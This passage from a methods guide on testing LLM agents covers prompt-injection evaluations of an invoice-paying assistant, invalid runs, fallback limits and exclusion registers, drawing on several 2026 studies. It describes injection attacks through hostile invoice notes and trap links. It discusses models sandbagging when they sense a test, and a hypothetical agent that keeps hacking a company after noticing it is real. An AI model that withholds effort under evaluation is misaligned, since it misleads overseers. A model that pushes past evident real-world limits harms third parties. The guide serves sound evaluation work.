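$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[A_t = P_t \ \text{and}\ P_t \neq R_t].$$

A low $C$ means that the executed actions can't distinguish the model's choice from the rule's. It doesn't prove that the model contributed nothing, because a good model and a good rule can reach the same answer independently. The tester needs cases in which the model and the rule should disagree. For example, if a supplier has changed banks and the user has confirmed it, the rule pays the old account but a competent model wouldn't.

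Sometimes the prompt already contains the action that a rule selected. *RuleSmith* (2026) describes a method for balancing a strategy game in which language models play both sides. Each turn, a script uses the units' positions to write a strategy guide with complete actions. The prompt includes this guide and an instruction to copy its actions exactly. When the model does so, the log contains a valid proposal and an identical executed action, even though the script selected the action.

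The published counts can't show how often this happened. Across 500 games, the larger of two models attempted 33,834 actions, and the game engine turned 1,126 of them (3.3%) into "pass", mostly because they conflicted with an earlier move in the same turn. The model may not have decided all of the other 96.7%, because the count doesn't separate copied actions from original ones and is not meant to include replies that the engine couldn't parse, for which it had already supplied a fallback. The larger model won 73 of 100 games as the Empire side against the smaller one, under rules balanced for two small models. Both models had a guide, so the larger one may have made better decisions or just copied more reliably. Rerunning the games without the guide would help separate these explanations.

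### Systems in which the model decided almost nothing

*Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that ranked first in GLEE, a competition of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Between games, GPT-5.5 revises the program that plays. During a game, the program can call another model, Grok-4.6, to choose among legal options that the code has prepared.

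Fu and colleagues recovered 57,179 actions, not counting messages, from part of the agent's development. The records contain 233 valid choices by the model, 223 of which matched the action the code had already picked. The model therefore changed ten of the recovered actions, or about one in 5,700.

The model had answered more often at first, making a valid choice for 9.1% of actions early in this period. Nearly all of these were decisions about whether to buy in the persuasion game. The model agreed with the code in 184 of those 185 buying decisions, and later revisions left these decisions to the code. A tester who checked only whether the model's choice matched the executed action would have credited the model with all 185, although removing the model would have changed only one.

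The remaining 56,946 actions have no record of a valid model choice. Fu and colleagues don't treat this as proof that code made them, because calls that failed or timed out usually left no record that could be linked to a game. In a later sample of 1,112 games with the runtime model switched off, however, they traced 10,244 of 10,292 actions to code and eight to a small statistical model. For nine of the 40 unclear cases, the log contains a candidate from a statistical model but doesn't show whether it replaced the code's choice.

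The agent's ranking is therefore almost no evidence of how well Grok-4.6 bargains. It is better evidence that GPT-5.5 can write and improve a bargaining program, since a model wrote the rules that determined the actions.

A company can also be wrong about how much its system uses a model. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps a large logistics company decide appeals about damaged parcels. A Python program applies a long list of rules, and a language model is supposed to handle cases that the rules leave open. Earlier documentation put the model's share at "<1%", but Zha and colleagues found that it was zero in the 3,349 cases they measured.

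No case reached the model because a rule just before the call to it approved every case that was still undecided. Developers had moved this rule ahead of the model in an earlier revision, and the documentation was out of date. Zha and colleagues compared the reason recorded for each decision with the fixed phrases that the rules produce, and confirmed that the model had decided none of the cases. If someone had tested this system by hiding instructions in the appeals, every attack on the model would have failed because the model made no decisions.

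They then changed the rule to send undecided cases to Claude Opus 4.6. In the first attempt, a network setting made every call fail, and the harness approved the affected cases. Accuracy on one set of cases looked about the same as before, so adding the model seemed harmless. Once the calls worked, accuracy fell by 1.0, 2.9 and 4.3 percentage points on the three sets of cases.

The model didn't decide every case sent to it. A safety rule changed some of its rejections to approvals. Zha and colleagues report that between 13.3% and 19.7% of cases involved a call to the model. These figures include overridden rejections and failed calls, so they are upper limits on the share of cases the model decided.

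### Separating a check from the code around it

When a harness adds several components at once, a better result doesn't show which one helped. Afoud and Wu tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require linking four facts. The agent answered none of ten questions without checks, and eight with checks but no separate planning step. The ten were five questions asked twice, and the second round with checks matched the first exactly, so the result amounts to four questions out of five.

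The improved version also had loop guards. If the model repeated a search, the harness returned the stored result with a warning. It ended the run after repeated replies that it couldn't parse, and it shortened long search results. The version without these parts often failed by making the same call until it hit a limit. The guard against repeated actions might have prevented those failures by itself, so Afoud and Wu don't attribute the improvement to checking. They plan to test loop guards without checks and checks without loop guards.

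The same problem can affect a defence against prompt injection. If a new verifier comes with a rule that stops the agent from opening a page twice, fewer attacks may succeed simply because the agent reads less hostile text. The tester needs runs with each part alone, with both and with neither.

An overly strict judge can also make two conditions identical. In another of Afoud and Wu's versions, a model wrote a plan and a judge then reviewed it. The judge rejected all five plans, usually because they could not guarantee what a search would return, which no plan could do. The harness then ran the questions without a plan, so this version produced the same outcomes as the one without a planner, at a higher cost.

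Vats used a placebo to test whether a controller's judgement mattered or only its interruptions of the agent. The placebo responded to the same kinds of events as a decision model called Jev but chose its answers at random, in the proportions Jev had used in earlier runs. On 21 tasks, the agent passed 73.0% of attempts with Jev and 71.4% with the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. Attempts with Jev cost 22% more, which Vats attributes to Jev's choices rather than to the interruptions themselves.

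The match was imperfect, however. Jev told the agent to check its work 0.51 times per attempt, compared with 0.33 times for the placebo, so Jev may have cost more partly because it asked for more checks. A tester could evaluate a payment guard the same way, by comparing it with one that blocks the same number of payments at random. If both stop the same share of attacks, the guard isn't recognising hostile payments.

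### When the model's own actions are not typical

Even a complete log shows only who chose an action during the test, and the same model may choose differently in real use. Suppose it infers that an invoice belongs to a test because the supplier is called "Example Ltd" and every amount is a round number. It then refuses to follow a hostile note that it would have obeyed in a working accounts department. The model made the decision and no rule changed it, but the result doesn't carry over to real invoices.

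Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If $T = 1$ means the model believes it is being tested, the tester may be measuring $\Pr(\text{pay B} \mid \text{note}, T=1)$ when the buyer needs $\Pr(\text{pay B} \mid \text{note}, T=0)$. The error can go in either direction, since a model might be more careful because it expects to be graded, or less careful because it believes no real money is at stake.

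Some tests make recognition very easy. In Nakatsu and Wang's study, the address of the gatekeeper's link contained the words "malicious" and "dummy", and the agents' instructions warned that the gatekeeper would use a link as a trap. The agents didn't repeat the link in any of the 15 runs. They may have refused because of their instructions alone, but the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a plausible link from a real customer.

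A tester can look for this problem by running the same attack with and without signs that it is a test. If the assistant pays B more often when the supplier has an ordinary name and the amounts look real, the original attack success rate was too low. Finding no difference is less conclusive, because the model may have noticed a sign that the tester missed. Finding no remarks about tests in the model's written reasoning is also weak evidence, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

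A model could also hold back effort without saying so, for example by working carelessly whenever it takes a task to be a security test. An authorship log would not reveal this, because the model itself would have chosen the careless actions.

An agent that withholds effort can appear to resist an attack, just as one that crashes can. Comparing clean and attacked runs won't reveal this if the agent holds back in both. The tester can describe the same clean task once as a security test and once as ordinary office work, then compare how much of it the agent completes each time.

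## Finding invalid runs and deciding what to do with them

Suppose a tester finishes 200 attacked runs of the invoice assistant and notices some odd ones. In a few, the payment service was down, so those runs are probably invalid. In three others, the assistant paid B within two steps, which it had never done before. That result is unwelcome, but it doesn't make the runs invalid, and excluding them would remove the behavior the test was meant to detect.

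A run is invalid if a stated condition of the test did not hold, so that the run can't help answer the test's question whatever its result. The tester should be able to state the criterion without mentioning the result. For example, a run can be invalid because the payment service was unreachable when the assistant chose a payee, but not because the assistant paid B for no clear reason, since that describes the result.

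A criterion can depend on the result without mentioning it. For example, dropping every run with fewer than five steps would remove the runs in which the assistant obeyed the note at once. The tester therefore also has to check what caused the condition to fail. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist) sort the endings of runs by cause in *AGIBenchmark*, which covers 1,080 runs of 15 open-weight models on 24 everyday, office and technical tasks. Server errors and crashes of the agent software count as infrastructure failures. Running out of the token budget, repeating itself until the software stops it, and answering in plain text without calling a tool count as the model's behaviour, and those runs keep whatever score they earned.

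In half of the tasks, the first attempt to change something returns an unclear status, like the payment timeout in the invoice example. Of the 360 runs meant to include this reply, 310 reached it. Zhu and colleagues keep the other 50 in the denominator because whether a run gets that far depends on the agent. The same reasoning applies to exposure to the attack. If the assistant never opens the invoice, the run is not evidence that the model resists the note, but it still counts when calculating the attack's success rate across all runs started. If the harness lost the note, the run is invalid for both purposes.

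### Pilots whose scores nobody reads

A fault wastes the least work if it is found before any run counts. Zhu and colleagues first did all 72 planned runs with Qwen3 8B, which was not one of the 15 models in their study. They looked for errors in the task code, runs that ended without explanation, repeated infrastructure failures and messages that never arrived. They did not look at the scores, so they could not adjust the tasks towards a result they wanted.

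The pilot showed none of these defects, but two error messages did not explain how to correct a rejected tool call, and the model kept sending the same bad call. In an attack test, those repeated calls could be mistaken for an effect of the attack. The researchers rewrote both messages, replayed the 72 recorded runs through the new code to confirm that nothing else had changed, and reran the six affected runs.

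A pilot on separate tasks instead lets the tester improve prompts without fitting them to the real test. For this reason, Lucca tuned the strategy game hexfolk on one group of starting positions and reserved another for the final games. Zhu and colleagues used both eight development tasks and the outside model.

Neither kind of pilot will find a fault that affects only one of the tested models. One small NVIDIA model in the study ended 64 of its 72 runs with text instead of a tool call. In 60 of those, the text was a tool call written in a format the model server didn't recognise. The server had parsed most of the model's earlier calls normally, so a single trial run could easily have missed the problem.

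Pilot data can also get into the results. In *HBEE*, a study of simulated insider threats, Ferrel (2026) found five old test runs in the folder that fed the analysis and moved them out. A worse case nearly occurred in the project behind *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether giving a model a fictional biography changes the code it writes. A planned dry run produced fake token counts that matched the expected result, and the analysis script would have read them as real data.

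### Thresholds fixed in advance

Ferrel simulated a company with 100 employees, all played by a language model. In most runs, one employee was an insider trying to steal data. Before starting the 100 runs, Ferrel decided to count a run as valid only if it reached step 100 and logged at least 9,500 employee actions. A normal run logs about 9,950. Infrastructure failures cut four runs short.

A fifth run was invalid because the scenario's script dismissed an employee called Aleksander near the start, and the random seed had made Aleksander the insider in that run. The action count could not show this problem, because losing one employee in 100 lowers the count by only about 1%. Ferrel recommends checking before each run that the script doesn't dismiss the insider.

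Whether a run is valid can depend on the measurement. All four short runs got past step 60, where the main measurements end, so Ferrel kept their data for those measurements. The main comparison found that colleagues suspected insiders less than they suspected randomly chosen innocent employees. It includes 40 insider runs, which seems possible only if it counts the run with the dismissed insider, although Ferrel excludes that run from two other analyses. Colleagues may have little suspicion of an employee who has left, so including the run would favour the finding. One run in 40 can't explain such a large difference, but the tester should still decide which runs to exclude from each analysis separately and state those exclusions.

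Another of Ferrel's thresholds worked badly, rejecting 23 of 40 runs. Some insiders had instructions to be discreet, and Ferrel rated samples of their messages to check whether they were. But from step 50 the scenario had forced every employee to write in a fixed template, which hid any discretion. A check that rejects more than half the runs should itself be examined.

Ferrel reported the results with and without the rejected runs, as planned. In one comparison, discretion changed the insider's suspicion rank by an average of 6.0 places in the eight pairs that passed and 4.6 places in all 20. Only the second average is within the preset limit of five places. Both confidence intervals extend well beyond that limit, so neither analysis rules out a practical difference.

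### A limit for the fallback rate

Lucca flags any hexfolk agent with errors on more than 2% of its decisions. Whether 2% is too high depends on the size of the effect the tester needs to detect, so the rule below starts from that size. The rule is the author's own derivation, not an established standard.

Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference in harm between attacked and clean runs that would change someone's decision, and let $m$ be the margin of error on that difference. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the fallback rates at the scored decision in attacked and clean runs. If the fallback is harmless, as when the harness holds the payment, each fallback might have replaced a reply that would have done harm, so the measured difference can be too small by at most $f_1$ or too large by at most $f_0$.

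A true effect of $\delta$ should still exceed the margin of error, which requires $\delta - f_1 > m$. A true effect of zero should not look like an effect of $\delta$, which requires $f_0 + m < \delta$. Both conditions give the same limit:

$$f_{\max} = \delta - m.$$

If the fallback always does harm, $f_1$ and $f_0$ swap roles and the limit stays the same.

Suppose a company cares about a rise of ten percentage points in the harm rate. With 500 attacked and 500 clean runs and harm rates near 20%, the margin of error is about five points, so the fallback rate should stay below 5% in each condition. With 200 runs of each kind, the margin is almost eight points and the limit falls to about 2%. If the margin $m$ is larger than the rise $\delta$, the test is too small even with no fallbacks.

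The limit is a minimum requirement, because at exactly $f_{\max}$ a true effect of $\delta$ would exceed the margin only about half the time in the worst case. Unusable replies need not count towards $f$ if their meaning is clear to a reader who doesn't know the condition. If $f$ exceeds the limit, the tester can still use the runs to report the range of possible harm rates.

### Gates and automatic stops

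Thresholds help only if someone acts on them. Salomon and colleagues describe two earlier failed attempts at their project. In one, they signed the analysis plan on the day they collected the data, and their measures could not detect the behaviour they were studying. In the other, they ran six models instead of the planned two under an unsigned plan, despite evidence that the tasks were too easy or too hard.

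The final study had a series of gates before data collection. The software would not start unless the list of models matched the plan exactly and someone outside the software had signed the plan at least 24 hours earlier. The next gates checked task difficulty and set the number of runs from the variation measured in a small trial. During the main run, the settings were locked and nobody read the replies. The AI agent running the study repeatedly refused to proceed while the plan was unsigned, and it stopped again when a setting didn't match the signed plan.

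A gate may not stop a flawed study if the rules let researchers amend it too easily. The two models passed about 92% and 97% of the coding tests without any biography, so the tasks were too easy and the difficulty gate should have blocked the study. Instead, the researchers went ahead after signing an amendment that stopped treating correctness as a main outcome. They disclosed the amendment and made it before seeing the main data, which is far better than changing the outcome afterwards. However, readers cannot verify the signature from the published files.

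Hexfolk shows what can happen without an automatic stop. While Lucca was testing two decision models, the account that paid for one of them ran out of credit. The model's calls began to fail, and the referee ended the player's turn, as its rule for failed calls required. The games continued and produced winners. The account for the other model also ran out, and Lucca stopped that run by hand.

The provider's out-of-credit error identifies this fault, which from the scores alone would have looked like a player that did very little. In the invoice test, running out of credit would trigger the fallback, which is to hold the payment, and the assistant would look perfectly secure.

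Lucca declared the whole first run invalid and repeated it, as the protocol required. The software now stops at the first out-of-credit error and does not record the game in progress. The paper describes the first run but uses none of its numbers. In the repeat, the two models had no provider errors and only six timeouts in 33,165 decisions.

The first run had a second fault: both providers rejected questions with only one option, which came up whenever ending the turn was the only legal action. The referee then ended the turn, so the fault raised the error count without changing any moves. Lucca's software now plays such moves without calling the model.

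### Comparing the logs on both sides

The invoice assistant's log might show a payment that the payment service never received, or omit one that it did. For every run, the tester can find these mismatches by comparing the number of orders, the payees and the amounts in the log with what the service received.

In their negotiation study, Nakatsu and Wang compared the sales agents' logs with the gatekeeper's, and all 30 runs matched. The gatekeeper's records also contained three conversations with no agent log, because the operator had interrupted those attempts. In each, the agent had completed four exchanges without winning a meeting.

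Leaving out the interrupted attempts makes the agents look better. One configuration won a meeting in two of its five complete runs (40%), but in two of seven (29%) when the interrupted attempts are counted. Nakatsu and Wang report both figures.

Nakatsu and Wang exclude two other attempts. One lost its login credentials before any message was sent, so it is clearly invalid. The other hit a rate limit and crashed after two messages. They added automatic retries and repeated it, but the exclusion is debatable. Every successful run in this part of the study got its meeting from the first message, so the crashed attempt had very probably failed already. Counting it would give two meetings in eight attempts.

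Matching logs show only that one side received what the other sent. In the recovery experiment, the logs matched even in the five runs where the harness had replaced the model's message, because both sides recorded the replacement.

Timing records can expose other faults. Zhu and colleagues timed each model request both at the model server and in the software that passed the request on. For two requests, the times differed by about 46 and 40 minutes. The laptop running the test had apparently gone to sleep, and its operator confirmed this for the second request. Neither run had exceeded a time limit, and both had ended because of something the model did. The researchers therefore kept the scores, as their rules required, and excluded only the durations from their speed comparisons.

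### Reading the prompts and the raw replies

A test's logs can match perfectly even when its prompt gives away the answer. Nakatsu and Wang first ran each configuration of their study once, in May 2026. The prompt for the agent that planned the messages included the example phrases "analyst backlog" and "overflow research", which together satisfied the gatekeeper's rule for granting a meeting. The comparison agents were instructed not to use that approach. Both configurations with the planning agent got a meeting on their first message.

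Nakatsu and Wang removed these passages before the October runs and listed the changes. The same two configurations then won meetings in one of five and two of five runs. The prompt changes may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also changed the model that wrote the gatekeeper's replies, and one run is weak evidence of a success rate. The agents' rules still mention overflow research because the company presents its service that way. Searching every prompt for phrases that the scorer accepts would expose this kind of leak before the first run.

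Reading raw replies can reveal faults that don't show up in a table of scores. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask the user needless questions and tried to correct this by changing the models' internal workings. They found five bugs in their harness, two of which would have produced a false conclusion.

The first of these was in the code that loaded OLMo-3 7B. The code left some of the model's weights unfilled. In a check that sends different prompts through the model, the internal activations were identical when they should have differed. Zavattari and colleagues replaced the loading code and now require every model to pass this check before they study its activations.

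The second bug was that the harness did not stop the model at the end of its turn, so the next speaker's label ran into the answer. "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user", which the parser misread. This made the original model look worse than it was, and every edited version look better by comparison.

The researchers noticed the bug when they reran the original model, before looking at an edited one, and its behaviour didn't match its earlier behaviour. After they fixed the bug, the original model's rate of needless questions stayed within eight percentage points of the earlier rate in all 13 comparisons. They reported the repaired results and disclosed the bug. Someone testing a new defence can do a similar check by rerunning the undefended agent and seeing whether the attack succeeds about as often as before.

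Zavattari and colleagues also found that the prompt caused what looked like a model failure. In 45–67% of episodes, three models asked a question, received the answer, and then asked again. The harness had not shown the agent its earlier question. When the researchers added it to the prompt, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they retested. Testers should therefore read the prompt the model received, because the template in the code may look fine even when the prompt is missing something.

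Another kind of audit scores the stored runs again with newly written code. Zhu and colleagues did this for all 1,080 runs, working from the written description of each task. The two scorers gave the same result for every goal outcome but differed on 12 other judgements. Nine of these were mistakes in the new scorer and three in the old one, which the researchers corrected. The AI assistant that wrote the second scorer had also helped write the first, so both scorers could contain the same misunderstanding of a task.

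### Choosing a remedy

Once the tester has found a fault, they have four main options: exclude the affected runs, repeat the whole batch, report a range of possible results, or change the claim.

A tester can safely exclude invalid runs when the fault had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour and every affected run can be identified. The attempt that lost its credentials before any message was sent meets both conditions. If the fault may also have affected runs that look normal, it is better to repeat the batch.

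Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, took the second route. The study compares ways of dividing a tax calculation among agents, and part of it forces one agent's call to time out. The harness had a defect in how it forced these timeouts, so Santos archived the 1,000 original timeout runs, corrected the harness and repeated them all. The paper discloses the defect and reports only the repeated runs.

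In the repeat, the accuracy of one agent working under a coordinating program unexpectedly rose from 72% without timeouts to 88% with them. These runs stay in the analysis because an unexpected result does not mean that a condition failed. The timeout made the agent start again, and it used almost three times as many tokens, so the extra attempt may explain the gain.

Repeating a batch doesn't help when the attack causes the fault. If a hostile note sets off the provider's filter, it will probably do so again. The tester then needs to report a range, or limit the claim to the whole system.

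Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a fault makes a run invalid. In the study by Salomon and colleagues, six replies from GPT-5.5 came back empty because the model had reached its token limit. Under the rules of Zhu and colleagues, such replies would count as the model's failures. Salomon and colleagues treat them as missing, but report the results both ways.

That was wise, because the six replies were not a random sample. All came from one task, and none came from runs without a biography. The researchers tested whether the biographies affected reply length differently in the two models. The result was clear without the six replies ($p = 0.00003$), but only just met the threshold of 0.0083 when they were included ($p = 0.008$).

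In the same study, the researchers discovered after the runs that the prompt for one of the 12 tasks included notes about what its hidden tests checked. All 40 runs of that task had the same prompt, so the leak didn't favour any biography, and the researchers kept the runs and disclosed the problem. However, a fault that is the same in every condition can still affect how strong the evidence looks. When the researchers repeated a stricter version of the reply-length analysis without that task, the result changed from $p = 0.007$ to $p = 0.019$, which no longer met the threshold.

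When a fault is part of the system being tested, evaluators can keep the result and change the claim they base on it. Zhu and colleagues do this with the NVIDIA model whose tool calls went unrecognised. They keep its scores but say these mainly reflect how well the model's format works with that version of the server. This matters to anyone planning to use the model with that server, but someone comparing models should not rely on the scores.

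### When the premise of the test was false

A false premise can invalidate a run's intended measurement, but the run can still provide evidence about something else. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice network and tells it that everything it can reach is simulated. But a configuration error has connected the model to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's system.

A score from such a run is hard to interpret as a measure of hacking skill in a closed environment, because the internet gives the agent information and routes that the test was not supposed to include. If the tester had planned to compare models without internet access, the run would be invalid for that comparison.

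The run is still important evidence about how the model behaved. For example, the log might show that the model found signs that the company was real, such as active customer accounts, and carried on anyway. Discarding the run because of the configuration error would discard that finding too.

The new claim is also limited because the tester had told the model that nothing was real, so the run doesn't show what the model would have done with an accurate description. A run that gets attention because something went wrong also can't show how often models behave this way. To estimate that rate, a tester would need to build a convincing but isolated copy of the internet, vary the signs that it is real, and record how the models respond.

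### Auditing and replacing runs without bias

People tend to look for bugs when a result surprises them, which can make the overall results less accurate. Suppose a tester measures ten models, each with a true attack success rate of 20%. Faults raise the measured rate to 40% for two models and lower it to 0% for two others, so the average is still 20%. The tester expects the models to be secure and investigates only the two high rates. Fixing those two lowers the average to 16%.

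The tester can avoid this by running the same automatic checks on every run and choosing runs for closer reading at random, with equal shares from each condition. Surprising results can get extra attention if the report says so. Zavattari and colleagues disclose that when they audited the bug in their episode runner, they already knew it had favoured their method. The repair counted against them, but such a disclosure is useful whichever method the repair favours.

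Replacing individual runs causes a similar problem. Suppose the model tries to pay B in 30% of attacked runs, and the provider's filter crashes half of those. If the tester replaces each crashed run until there are 100 complete ones, the measured rate will be about 18%, because $0.15 / 0.85 \approx 0.18$. Excluding the crashed runs without replacing them would give the same rate, but readers would see that some were missing, whereas a table with replacements shows all 100.

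Ferrel reran two simulations because the insider had described its plan to stay discreet instead of acting on it. This was a fault in the role-play Ferrel wanted to study, but it was also model behavior. A rerun gives the model another chance to behave as the researcher intended, so the results should include both attempts.

Repeating a run with the same random seed can still give a different result. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, eleven runs were accidentally carried out twice with the same seeds. In three pairs, both copies ran on the same machine and were identical. In the other eight, the copies ran on machines with different graphics drivers and differed. Five of those eight pairs differed in the score or in whether a scheduled message reached the agent. Anyone free to choose which copies to keep could therefore have influenced the reported scores. The researchers kept the copies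 specified in a table they had fixed before the runs.

Their rule for infrastructure failures is similarly strict. They rerun the failed episode once, with the same seed, and keep both records. Lucca's rule for hexfolk is to rerun the whole batch and report both runs. This means replaying more games, but it leaves no choice about which ones to replace.

### An exclusion register

A tester can record all these decisions in an exclusion register, a list of every run that someone questioned, including those that stayed in the results. For the invoice test, it might begin like this:

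| Runs | Problem | Found in | Results known? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 attacked, 11 clean | Payment service down | Service's log | No | Repeat that day's whole batch |
| 9 attacked, 0 clean | Provider blocked the reply | Harness's log | No | Keep and report a range |
| 40 attacked | Harness cut off the note | Search of the prompts | Yes | Repair, then repeat with matching clean runs |
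| 3 attacked | Assistant paid B within two steps | Tester's query | Yes | Keep, because no condition failed |

Counting the runs by condition can reveal a cause. The service failure affected attacked and clean runs about equally, so it was probably unrelated to the attack. The provider blocked replies in nine runs, all of them attacked. This suggests that the hostile note caused the blocking, so those runs are part of the result.

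The column for whether anyone knew the results matters because a decision made after the results are known needs closer scrutiny, even when it is correct. Each entry should also give the rule that applied, the rule's date, and the decision's effect on the final figure. Ferrel published such a log with six departures from the original plan, including the short runs and the dismissed insider.

The tester should also keep the raw data from invalid runs, since someone may later disagree with a decision or find another use for the data. The log files from the May 2026 negotiation runs were lost because the software wrote them to a temporary folder. Only 353 lines survive, copied into an internal report, so nobody can check those runs in full.
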